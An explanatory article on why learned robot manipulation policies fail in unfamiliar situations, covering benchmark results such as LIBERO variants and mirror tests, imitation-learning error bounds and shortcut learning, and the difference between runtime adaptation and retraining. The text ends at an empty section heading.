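# Why learned robot policies fail in unfamiliar situations, and how runtime adaptation differs from retraining

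## What is a learned robot policy, and when is it out of distribution?

A robot policy is a function that takes what a robot senses, and often an instruction in words, and returns what the robot should do next. Engineers can write this function by hand as a program of explicit motions, but a learned policy is a neural network whose output depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. The input usually consists of camera images, the instruction, and the robot's joint positions. The output is a motor command, such as a target angle for each joint or a small movement of the gripper.

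Most learned policies for handling objects start from imitation learning. A person performs the task, typically by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. Each such recording is a demonstration. Training then adjusts the weights until the network's output for each recorded observation comes close to the recorded action. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, this is ordinary supervised learning, with the observation as input and the demonstrator's action as the label. With N recorded pairs of observation oᵢ and action aᵢ, and an error measure L, training searches for the weights θ that minimise

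L(π(o₁; θ), a₁) + L(π(o₂; θ), a₂) + … + L(π(o_N; θ), a_N).

The sum has no term for success at the task or for unrecorded situations. In those situations the policy still returns an action, but the demonstrations constrain that action only indirectly, through whatever regularities the network learned from them.

### From one task to many

Zhao, Kumar and colleagues showed in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) that a narrow policy needs little data. They built a two-armed rig for under $20,000. A person moves two small arms by hand, two larger arms copy the motion, and the system logs images and joint positions 50 times a second. After training on about 50 demonstrations, or ten minutes of data, the robot slotted in a battery or opened a small condiment cup in 80–90% of attempts. Each new task needed its own demonstrations and training run.

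The same work introduced action chunks to robot imitation. Instead of one action per observation, the policy predicts the next k actions, and the robot carries them all out before the policy receives a new observation. This divides the number of decisions per attempt by k, so there are fewer points at which a small error can push the robot away from the recorded paths and grow. But the robot also reacts more slowly. If a cup slips just after an observation, the robot carries out the rest of the chunk as though the cup were still in place. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by querying the policy at every time step and averaging the overlapping predictions for the same moment. Another remedy is to discard most of each chunk. In *Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026), the policy generates 50 steps and the robot executes ten before the policy predicts again.

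Sensing, predicting a chunk of actions, moving and sensing again form a closed loop. The loop lets a robot correct for a cup that has moved, because the next image shows the cup in its new place. The robot cannot correct for anything the observation leaves out, and Kadam and Parsa (2026) note in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, that most of these policies receive only the current observation. A robot that has just pulled on a locked door may therefore get almost the same input as before, and is likely to pull again.

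Two lines of work led to policies that handle many tasks. In 2022 Google's SayCan system used a language model to break a chore into steps, but other software still had to produce each movement, as Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Google also trained a single policy, RT-1, on about 130,000 recorded attempts at more than 700 tasks. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *RT-2*. They started with a vision-language model (VLM), a general model that turns images and text into text, and trained it further on a mixture of web data and robot demonstrations from an office kitchen. To represent actions as text, they divided each dimension of movement into 256 bins, so that each action became a string of eight integers. They called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

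RT-2 could place an object on a particular number or icon that was never mentioned in its demonstrations, and with some written reasoning it chose a rock as an improvised hammer. Web training let it use the motions in its robot data on more objects and at more target locations, but taught it no new motions. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters (weights), issued commands only one to three times a second.

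Models have since become smaller and faster. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, according to Kadam and Parsa, and many use flow matching, which generates a smooth chunk by refining random noise over several steps. One of these, Physical Intelligence's π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. It computes a chunk in 73 milliseconds and can control a robot at up to 50 commands a second. Its successor, π0.5, cleaned homes that were not in its training data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) also accepts richer inputs, such as an image of the next subgoal. Google DeepMind extended its own line of models to whole-body control in July 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*) and followed in November with *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026).

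General models are also starting to control robots. Williams reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is not a specialised robot model, specified gripper positions directly and briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of π0.5. It pauses for seconds before each movement, which makes it too slow for most practical tasks for now.

### What counts as out of distribution

A situation is out of distribution for a policy when it differs from the situations represented in the training data in a way that can affect what the policy does. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that the field has no agreed precise definition and describes two perspectives. The statistical perspective is concerned with whether training data and deployment data come from different probability distributions. The functional perspective is concerned with the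 range of inputs on which a particular network's predictions can be trusted. An input can be out of distribution in one sense but not the other. A network may fail on an input that was merely rare in training, while new wallpaper changes the distribution of images but may not change the policy's actions. Whether a situation is out of distribution therefore depends on the policy as well as the situation.

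For robots, it helps to ask what has changed and whether the correct action has changed too. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies single changes to a base task, such as "put carrot on plate". A change is visual if the distribution of initial images differs, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert policy (one that succeeds at the task) would act differently. Replacing the carrot with a zucchini is all three, because the image, the instruction and the grasp all change. For household robots, it is useful to distinguish five kinds of change.

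| What changes | Household example | Can the camera show it? | Does the correct action change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The usual mug in another colour | Yes | No |
| Geometry | A taller mug, or a higher counter | Yes | Yes: the same kind of motion, in a different place |
| Dynamics | A full mug where the robot expects an empty one | Often not | Yes: more force, or a gentler path |
| Instruction | "Put the carrot in the sink" instead of "on the plate" | No, the change is in the words | Yes, unless the new words only rephrase the old ones |
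| Affordance | A cupboard door that slides instead of swinging | Sometimes | Yes: a different kind of motion |

An affordance is an action that an object permits a given robot, such as pulling, pushing, twisting or scooping. Gao and colleagues' taxonomy puts a hidden latch under the same heading as hidden weight, since both are unobserved changes to an object. They belong in separate rows because their remedies differ. A robot can usually handle a heavy mug with the familiar motion and adjusted commands, but more force is the wrong way to open a latched door.

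Whether the correct action changes is too coarse a test by itself. A taller mug needs a higher grasp, but the image shows the height, so a single rule from images to actions covers both mugs. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the relation between input and correct output does not. Hidden weight and hidden latches change that relation, because the same image now goes with a different correct action. Robotics researchers have tested this form of concept shift much less. Of the 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and policy papers that Gao and colleagues compared, only two considered hidden changes to an object, and their own new benchmark leaves such changes out.

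### New scene, same action; same scene, new action

Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pan on a sofa. The pan can be grasped the same way as before, but if every pan in the training data sat in a kitchen, the network may have learned to rely on the background to identify the object, in which case the sofa is enough to make the grasp fail. *VLS* (2026), a method for steering an existing policy, is based on the stronger claim that such failures rarely come from missing motor skills. That is plausible for pans on sofas, but much less so when an object requires a motion that no demonstration contains, a limit Brohan and colleagues encountered with RT-2.

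The opposite case, in which an object looks familiar but moves differently, is harder. *Learning to Explore Hidden Kinematics for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026) introduces 100 simulated doors and drawers. Half have displaced or rotated handles. The other half look exactly like familiar objects, but their joints turn or slide along different axes. Suppose a policy meets two such look-alike doors equally often, one of which opens only by motion A and the other only by motion B, and gets a single try at each. Because the input is the same, the policy chooses A with the same probability p on both doors. It succeeds with probability p on one door and at most 1 − p on the other, so its average success rate is at most one half, whatever its weights and however many demonstrations it was trained on.

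A policy may need information that neither its training nor its current observation provides. *AdaManip* (2025) includes a simulated microwave whose lock is invisible from outside, so the robot has to pull the handle first and press the button if the door stays shut. Demonstrations can teach this routine, but only the pull can reveal whether this particular microwave is locked, and the policy has to receive the result in some form. A policy may also need information about past events. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a packing robot that can grasp every part but still needs a demonstration to establish the order and a history to identify what it has already packed.

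### Three places to make a change

All of this fits into one expression:

a = π(o, c; θ)

Here a is the action or chunk of actions, o is the current observation, θ is the weights, and c is the context, which is everything else the model receives, such as the instruction, demonstrations, a record of earlier attempts, and written lessons. When a policy fails in deployment, its operators can change c or the system around π, or they can change θ.

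Runtime adaptation keeps the weights θ fixed throughout deployment, which Huang and colleagues write as θₜ₊₁ = θₜ = θ₀. The simplest version changes c, as in *VLRLA* (2026), where the policy generates actions from a growing memory of past interactions and rewards. *VLS* instead changes the sampling so that the frozen policy refines noise into a more suitable trajectory.

A third version, described in *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), leaves the plan alone and corrects the commands. In the paper's example, a robot carries a box of cream cheese under a hidden load of 35 newtons, roughly the weight of 3.5 kilograms. The policy plans the usual route, and the box falls short of the basket. After each chunk, the software compares the actual motion with the commands that would have produced it on the original robot. If the arm moved half as far as commanded, the software increases the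 next commands accordingly. It fits a few numbers using a closed-form formula, but they are not part of θ.

Retraining changes the policy's weights θ. Each gradient update, θ ← θ − η∇L, changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error L on some data, where η is a small step size. The new weights remain in use for later tasks. Fine-tuning on new demonstrations and reinforcement learning from trial and error are both forms of retraining.

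Test-time training lies in between. It makes a small number of gradient updates during deployment, usually to a small part of the network. *RoboTTT* (2026) updates a set of "fast weights" while the robot works and keeps the remaining weights frozen. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the policy during execution, using a reward for step-by-step progress. Hiratsuka and colleagues update only after collecting ten attempts at a task. They keep the successful attempts and run 200 updates on about 370,000 added parameters.

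*TTT-VLA* (2026) is hard to place in this scheme because its gradient updates change only a latent prompt, a learned vector that enters the model alongside the observation. The prompt is therefore part of c, but updating it by gradient makes the method a form of test-time training, with similar risks. The prompt tended to collapse when it changed continuously during operation, so the main method updates it from a stored batch of interactions.

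Huang and colleagues suggest settling such cases by undoing one change at a time. The tester removes the demonstration, clears the memory, or restores the old weights, and sees which step brings back the old behaviour.

A method's name in the literature is not a reliable guide to whether it changes parameters. Zhang and colleagues use "test-time adaptation" for a method that takes no gradient steps, while Hiratsuka and colleagues use the phrase in their subtitle for a method that consists of gradient steps. The term "frozen policy" can also mislead, because six of the seven rival methods that Zhang and colleagues test leave the policy frozen but take gradient steps on something else, such as a separate model of the robot's dynamics. Huang and colleagues count an update to any neural component at deployment as a change of parameters, even if the rest of the system stays fixed.

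## How much do current policies lose when the scene changes?

Most measurements of this loss build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks released in 2023 to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks. Tests of robot policies normally use 40 of these tasks, in four groups of ten. In one group, the robot puts a black bowl on a plate, picking it up from a different place in each task. In another, it puts a different grocery item in a basket each time. The other two groups include opening a drawer, turning on a stove and longer jobs such as putting two moka pots on the stove. Policies train on demonstrations of these tasks and then attempt them in the simulator, where many recent policies succeed more than 95% of the time.

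### Why a score above 90% misleads

As Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the test tasks are the training tasks, with the same instruction, objects, background and condition for success. Only the starting positions of the objects differ, usually by too little to see. A high score therefore shows only that a policy can repeat a familiar motion with small corrections. A policy that locates the soup in the image would earn the same score as one that has learned where the soup normally stands.

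Zhou and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by moving the objects farther. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, and π0 failed every time once an object was more than 0.2 distance units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. A policy that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on also failed consistently when a longer instruction combined the two tasks.

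The paper's main result, a drop in success rate from above 90% to 0%, came from moving objects or changing the task. But π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks after the objects were moved. Repainting objects, rewording instructions and changing backgrounds lowered success rates less, by amounts that varied between policies.

### Reaching for things that are not there

The way these attempts fail is as informative as the rate. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a much larger successor, describes three patterns, all of which also appear in the 2025 work:

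- The target is missing or different. With the instruction to pick up the salad dressing, the robot grasps a can of alphabet soup that stands in its place. If the table is empty at that spot, the robot closes its gripper on air.
- The instruction is nonsense. Given a string of random letters, the robot makes almost the same movements as before.
- The target has moved. The gripper goes to the place where the object stood in the demonstrations.

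*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of the instruction more systematically. When the researchers deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, did about as well as before on the grocery tasks and lost much of its success only on the longer tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

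*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a single irrelevant clause to the original instruction, which was otherwise unchanged. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to about 0.5% of its normal level, while five of the seven policies tested kept 60–73% of theirs. The words clearly affect what OpenVLA-OFT does, though apparently not through their meaning. An unfamiliar instruction format is one possible cause.

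The two LIBERO-PRO papers also differ on what the three patterns prove. The first attributes them to rote memorisation of action sequences and layouts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* is rightly more cautious. It concludes that the patterns show a policy responds too little to changes that matter, and that memorisation is only one possible cause.

### How large the losses are now

In an early measurement of this loss, Fei and colleagues tested ten policies, changing one thing before each attempt. Moving the main camera cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%, and starting the arm in a different pose cut it to 6.6%. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera moved and to 37.2% when the arm's starting pose changed. Part of its advantage comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist, since a version without one fell to 16.8% when the main camera moved. They call such changes modest, which is debatable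 because some of them double the camera's distance from the scene or swing it far around the table.

The 2026 benchmarks cover newer policies and many more kinds of change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* has 42 kinds. Of these, 22 are static changes, which are in place before the attempt starts, and 20 are runtime changes, which happen while the robot is working. Together they affect the objects and their layout, the surroundings, the camera images, the robot itself, the timing and execution of commands, and the wording of the instruction. Every change preserves the original goal, and the researchers reviewed all the altered tasks six times to remove impossible ones. They then ran 17 policies on eight tasks.

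Without any change, the policies succeeded in 63.8–98.5% of attempts. Runtime changes, made during an attempt, lowered success rates by 16.7 to 32.5 percentage points, with an average of 26.5. Static changes, made before the start, lowered them by 25.1 to 41.8 points, with an average of about 32. These averages don't show that runtime changes are easier in general, because the two sets contain different changes. When the same change appears in both sets, which version is harder varies. LingBot-VA, the policy that scored highest without changes, succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when a container had moved before the start and 29.2% when it moved during the attempt. Camera moves had the opposite effect, with 6.3% success when the camera had moved before the start and 60.8% when it moved during the attempt.

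A high score in the usual scenes was also a poor predictor of robustness. FastWAM is a world-action model, a policy trained to predict future observations as well as actions. It scored 97.8% in the usual scenes, compared with 93.3% for π0.5, but under runtime changes it scored 70.1%, compared with 73.8% for π0.5.

Chen and colleagues found losses of a similar size with a different set of faults. They applied 22 faults at three strengths across all 40 tasks, for 13,200 altered attempts per policy. The seven policies' success rates fell from 79.0–97.0% to 39.7–62.7%. Some of these losses are hard to interpret. For example, TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its normal success under both mild and strong motion blur, so the blur may not be the only cause of the loss.

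### One change in the middle of an attempt

Comparing separate attempts has a weakness. Two attempts at the same task can drift apart before anything in the scene changes, so a failure after the change might have happened anyway. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, solved this by pairing attempts:

1. The policy performs the task without interference, and the software records every action.
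2. The simulator returns to the same starting state and replays those actions exactly, until the gripper first comes within 18 centimetres of a chosen object.
3. One thing changes. The target might jump to a new position, or the camera might shift.
4. The policy takes over again and tries to finish.

Up to the event, both attempts have the same history. Any difference in average success is therefore an effect of the event.

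All 14 policies did worse after the event, losing between 11.0 and 25.7 points over 8,000 pairs each. Many of the undisturbed attempts, which come from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, already contain an unfamiliar camera angle or layout. The losses after the event are therefore additional, and even the best policy, MolmoAct2, started at only 80.3%.

The average drop in success rate can make a weak policy look robust, because it has few successes to lose. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, at 11.0 points. But it succeeded in only 26.1% of the undisturbed attempts, and the scene change turned 56.1% of those successes into failures. MolmoAct2 dropped 13.4 points and lost the smallest share of its successes of any policy, but a single change still turned 20.8% of them into failures.

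Moving the target reduced performance the most for 11 of the 14 policies. A camera shift was worst for X-VLA, and image noise was worst for DiT4DiT and Fast-WAM, whose score fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. Changes to lighting and to the room's visual theme generally had much milder effects.

Zhang and colleagues also compared attempts that began in the new camera view with attempts in which the view changed midway, to check whether the new view itself or the interruption causes the problem. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of attempts with the normal view, 12.4% when the view changed midway and only 1.3% when the attempt began in the new view. For π0.5 the figures were 79.5%, 55.3% and 51.3%. The new view itself therefore causes most of the drop, and progress made under the familiar view helps a little.

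A robot that is still working through an action chunk reacts late to a change in the scene. Observing more often reduces the delay, but this is of limited use if the policy responds badly to what it sees. In LIBERO-MAX, success after the event stayed 11.1–23.0 points below normal across 18 combinations of policy and interval between observations. X-VLA did better when it observed less often, with its success rate rising from 10.8% with a new observation every two actions to 39.2% with one every 16. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports similarly mixed results, with the best average when robots carried out half of each chunk.

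### Which changes hurt and which hardly matter

The results for π0.5 in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* show how uneven the losses are. Its normal success rate in that benchmark is 93.3%.

| Change | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant objects move during the attempt | 97.4% |
| The table has a new texture | 94.2% |
| Someone rewords the instruction during the attempt | 94.2% |
| The lighting changes during the attempt | 92.1% |
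| The target moves while the robot is approaching it | 50.4% |
| An obstacle appears on the path | 21.1% |
| The camera moves during the attempt | 16.3% |
| The camera is in a different place from the start | 0.0% |

The changes in the first four rows don't alter the correct motion, while a moved target or a blocked path requires a different one. A moved camera is harder to classify. The correct motion stays the same, but every object appears in a different part of the image, so the policy has to relate images to movements in a new way.

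Policies also tolerated some visual changes in other tests. In LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT lost only 4.7 points when the background changed. In LIBERO-MAX, most policies lost less than 8 points to changes of appearance and added clutter. But tolerance depends on the policy. The original OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera, lost 72 points when Fei and colleagues changed the lighting.

At the other extreme, *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), which used the LIBERO-PRO changes, reports success near 0% when an object of another category replaces the target. The new object differs in size, shape, weight and affordance, so the learned motion no longer fits.

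Faults inside the robot can reduce success as much as any change in the scene. Chen and colleagues found that errors in the robot's estimate of its own gripper position left policies with 39% of their normal success on average, and delayed commands left them with 48%. The most damaging fault they tested was covering part of the camera image, which left policies with 33%.

These rankings depend on how large each benchmark's designers chose to make each change. With a new obstacle in the scene, π0.5 fails most attempts in LIBERO-Pro2.0, but obstacles in LIBERO-MAX lowered no policy's success rate by more than 8.3 points. Zhang and colleagues measured how the size of a camera shift affects success. When the attempt began in the new view, reducing the shift to a quarter of its full strength raised X-VLA's success rate from 1.3% to 36.0%. A household robot's losses will depend on how far its cameras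 and furniture move.

### Several changes at once

Several things usually change at once in a home, so *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tests five policies on combinations of two or three changes. Three of these combinations reduced every policy's success rate to between 9.2% and 12.9%, although each change alone had left it at 69.6% or higher.

One of the three combines a new object colour with a change in the shape of the container and the way the object has to fit into it. π0.5 succeeded in 92.5% of attempts when only the colour changed and 70.0% when only the container changed. With both changes, it succeeded in 12.5%, compared with the roughly 65% (0.925 × 0.700) expected if the two changes caused failures independently.

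There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. All three combinations include the container change, and 12.5% is exactly one in eight. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so the policies may have solved one almost every time and failed the other seven. That could reflect a real interaction between the changes or a quirk in how the simulator builds the combined scenes. Other combinations did little harm. With extra clutter, a robot calibration error and moving objects combined, the five policies still scored 73.3–87.1%.

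The container does not explain all of the losses, though. π0.5 succeeded in 65.3% of attempts when the object dropped on the way and in 94.2% when the instruction was reworded, but in only 17.5% when both happened. Fei and colleagues had also found, in 2,000 attempts per condition, that pairs of changes harmed OpenVLA-OFT more than their separate effects would predict. These results show that losses can compound, but not that any two changes a policy tolerates separately will make its success rate collapse when combined.

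### Mirrors, and a test on real robots

Mirrors are common in homes, but none of the LIBERO tests include them. A mirror shows convincing images of objects where there is nothing to grasp. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the RoboDojo-Mirror benchmark to test this problem. They ran five policies on eight simulated tasks with no mirror, one upright mirror, two upright mirrors, or a mirrored tabletop.

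Without mirrors, the policies had success rates of 60.8–72.5%. Averaged over the three mirror conditions, those rates fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points. Some robots reached for reflections, and others misjudged the position of the real object. On three grasping tasks, the success rate of the policy VPP2 fell from 97.8% to 4.4% when the tabletop became a mirror. In 95.6% of attempts with the mirrored tabletop, the robot closed its gripper without grasping anything and then lifted the empty gripper.

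OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the general model that controls robots slowly, lost the least, an average of 10.8 points. It had only 40 attempts per condition, so the true loss could plausibly be as low as 2 points or as high as 20. With two mirrors, the robot touched the glass in 85% of attempts, more often than with any other policy, but Astra still completed the task in 52.5% of attempts.

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the upright-mirror tests on two policies, using plain panels of the same shape. With two mirrors, the policy WALL-OSS failed in 25 trials where it had succeeded with panels, and the reverse happened only twice, so reflections themselves cause some failures. But the paired results also imply that plain panels cut WALL-OSS's success rate from 67.5% to about 26% with one panel and 34% with two. Much of the loss from upright mirrors therefore seems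 to come from putting any unfamiliar board beside the workspace. The mirrored tabletop is better evidence about reflections because it changes only the finish of an existing surface.

The researchers then moved to a real Franka robot arm, with four tasks and ten attempts per task in each condition.

| Policy | No mirror | Upright mirror | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.5% | 52.5% | 27.5% |
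| FastWAM | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

Both policies stacked blocks in eight of ten attempts without a mirror and in none on the mirrored tabletop. Each overall figure comes from 40 attempts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drops on the tabletop are too large to be chance. They show that a visual change can cause severe losses outside simulation too.

### What simulation leaves out

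Real robots face difficulties that simulators reproduce only roughly. *X2Real* (2026), itself a simulation benchmark, lists sensor noise, contact physics, control delays and hardware quirks. Some LIBERO tests are also deliberately simplified. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, mass, friction and stiffness never change. When an object "drops", the simulator places it within reach instead of letting it fall, so it can't roll under a cupboard or break.

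When Chen and colleagues varied mass and friction between half and twice the normal values, policies kept about 70% of their normal success on average, one of the smaller losses they list. That result is weak evidence of how policies would handle a door with a hidden latch. None of the LIBERO tests include an object that looks familiar but opens in a new way, so their averages leave out one of the hardest cases for a household robot.

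Tests on real robots could fill these gaps, but slowly. Chen and colleagues ran 93,800 attempts in simulation, while the mirror study included only 240 on the real arm. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a statistical model that predicts how a policy will do under untested conditions, and software that uses it to pick the next test whose result should be most informative. This typically took at least 20–40% fewer attempts than random testing. Even so, the study took 2,331 real attempts to cover three tasks and three kinds of variation.

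## Why does a policy act wrongly on unfamiliar objects instead of stopping?

A learned policy always returns some action. It returns standing still only where training has linked that action to what the cameras show, and demonstrators rarely stand still in the middle of a task, so the robot moves. The movement is often wrong because small errors accumulate, the policy relies on cues that merely accompany the right action, it replays memorised motions, or its data contain no example of the action that the object requires.

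### How small errors accumulate

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a policy that learns to steer in a driving game by copying a person. Its error on held-out demonstrations is about as low as its training error, so by the usual test the training has worked. But on the track it fails three or four times per lap, and more recordings of normal driving don't fix this. The person in the recordings stays near the middle of the road, so when a small steering error takes the car towards the edge, the camera shows views that hardly occur in the data, and the policy is more likely to make another error.

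Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step costs between 0 (no harm) and 1 (complete failure). Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator visits. If J stands for the expected total cost, then

J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

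Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a short informal argument for the square in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. They assume that every step carries the same independent risk ε of a first error and that the policy never recovers from an error.

1. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1).
2. Step t and all later steps are then lost, at a cost of T − t + 1.
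3. The expected cost is the sum over all t: εT + ε(1 − ε)(T − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1).
4. Since 1 − ε is at most 1, the sum is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2, which never exceeds T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of steps that an error can spoil.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the chance of an attempt without any error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each error spoiled only its own step, the robot would lose one step per attempt on average. If an error spoils everything after it, the sum in the third line comes to about 37 lost steps. A task half as long would lose about 11, so doubling the length more than triples the loss. The bound gives T²ε = 100, which is no restriction, because a 100-step attempt can't lose more than 100 steps. The bound shows how losses can grow with the length of a task, but it is much too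 loose to predict a particular robot's success rate.

The 37% figure depends on errors being independent, but real errors tend to cluster around hard moments such as a grasp. In the extreme case, one attempt in a hundred is wrong at every step and the other 99 have no errors, which gives the same average ε.

The argument also assumes that no error can be undone. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves a milder bound of uTε on the extra cost, where u is the most that a single error can add if the demonstrator takes over right after it. For example, u is small if the worst error nudges a cup and large if it knocks the cup off the table. But here ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and ordinary demonstrations provide no labels for those. DAgger, the paper's method for collecting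 those labels, is a form of retraining.

Rajaraman and colleagues also found that, in the worst case, no method of learning from the demonstrator can avoid the quadratic growth without knowledge of how actions change the world. But they point out that behavioural cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's example perfectly after a single demonstration, so not every task should be expected to produce quadratic growth.

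All of these results count exact mismatches between the policy and the demonstrator. That works for a choice between "left" and "right", but joint angles are continuous, so a policy that is slightly off at every step has ε = 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the errors instead and reached a more pessimistic result. They constructed control problems that look harmless, with a smooth demonstrator and a system in which disturbances die out exponentially fast. For any learning method that returns a smooth policy with at most a constant amount of random noise, some problem in this family makes the error in deployment exponentially larger than the achievable error on the demonstrations. The ratio grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T, which is about 130 for 100 steps, until the error reaches a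 ceiling.

The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the same commands, with too few demonstrations to tell them apart. Corrections that steady one system amplify errors in the other. In a simulation of such a problem, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the policies learned by imitation, because the system settles by itself.

The theorem doesn't cover policies that use action chunks, diffusion policies (which generate actions by refining random noise), or policies with memory. In the simulation, diffusion did better than plain cloning, and better still with chunks. But Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that when a system is unstable on its own, there are problems where no method that learns only from demonstrations can keep error from growing exponentially.

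Accumulated errors explain how a robot gets from a familiar scene into an unfamiliar one. An unfamiliar object makes the scene unfamiliar from the first step, so the robot's first wrong movement needs another explanation.

### Cues that only accompany the right action

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate one with a car. A network learns to brake from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recordings almost perfectly. On the road it is useless, because the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake. Covering the dashboard removes information and improves the driving, since the network then has to rely on the pedestrian in front of the car.

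A policy can mistake an effect of the demonstrator's action, or something that merely accompanies it, for the action's cause. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and most researchers call it causal confusion. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal the mistake because they contain the same correlation. To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, it appeared as a small number on the screen, and the policy predicted held-out demonstrations better with the number but played worse. They also cite a simulated driving experiment in which a network given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, but drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

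*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on this case, in which the policy learns to repeat its previous action. A history of recent actions would let the policy detect that a pull has failed, which could help the robot that keeps pulling on a locked door. But the same history can also teach the policy to keep pulling, because in recordings of smooth, successful pulls, the best predictor of a pull is that the previous action was also a pull.

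Large policies take similar shortcuts. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded attempts from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a coke can instead. The two tasks come from different laboratories' recordings, and the policies had apparently learned to infer the task from the surroundings.

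They trace this to the way the collection came about. Each laboratory recorded a few tasks with a few camera positions and backgrounds, so every sub-dataset has little variety. The sub-datasets also barely overlap, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation. In such data an irrelevant feature, like the camera angle, reveals which laboratory made the recording, and that narrows down the task. For two sub-datasets of equal size with nothing in common, they derive the strength of the link between a relevant factor (say, the task) and an irrelevant one (the viewpoint):

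link = 4 / (C + 4)

The link is measured by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the factors are unrelated and 1 when each fully determines the other. C is the total variety within the two sub-datasets, calculated in bits by adding the entropies of both factors in each sub-dataset. If each laboratory uses one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each uses four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, in all combinations, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the link falls to one third.

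Varying the viewpoint within each laboratory only weakens the shortcut, because the viewpoint still identifies with certainty which laboratory made the recording. Overlap between the laboratories' viewpoints removes this link, since a viewpoint that occurs in both sub-datasets no longer identifies either one.

Instructions can lose their influence in the same way. *APT* derives how little a policy may gain from reading them, and *APT* (2026) uses only basic information theory to do so. If v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, then

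H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where H is the uncertainty that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. The left side is how much the instruction helps to predict the action, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction still is after a look at the scene. If every scene in the data comes with a single instruction, the right side is zero, and a policy that ignores words can reach the lowest possible loss. Training also tends towards that solution because it is simpler. *LangForce* (2026) identifies the same condition, training scenes that nearly determine the goal, as the source of what it calls the vision shortcut. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) adds that objects from a trained task draw policies back to that task, even when the instruction asks for something else.

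A policy can also use words as shortcuts. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested policies on new combinations of familiar positions and colours, which required only familiar movements. In one type of failure, the word "red" triggered a downward movement wherever the red object was. In another, the robot took the top object whatever colour the instruction named.

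These experiments show that policies use shortcuts, but mostly when the data was built to contain them. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify which particular cues a policy has picked up from a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment. An engineer who sees a robot reach for the wrong part of an unfamiliar cupboard usually can't tell which feature of the image caused the mistake.

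### Replaying recorded motions

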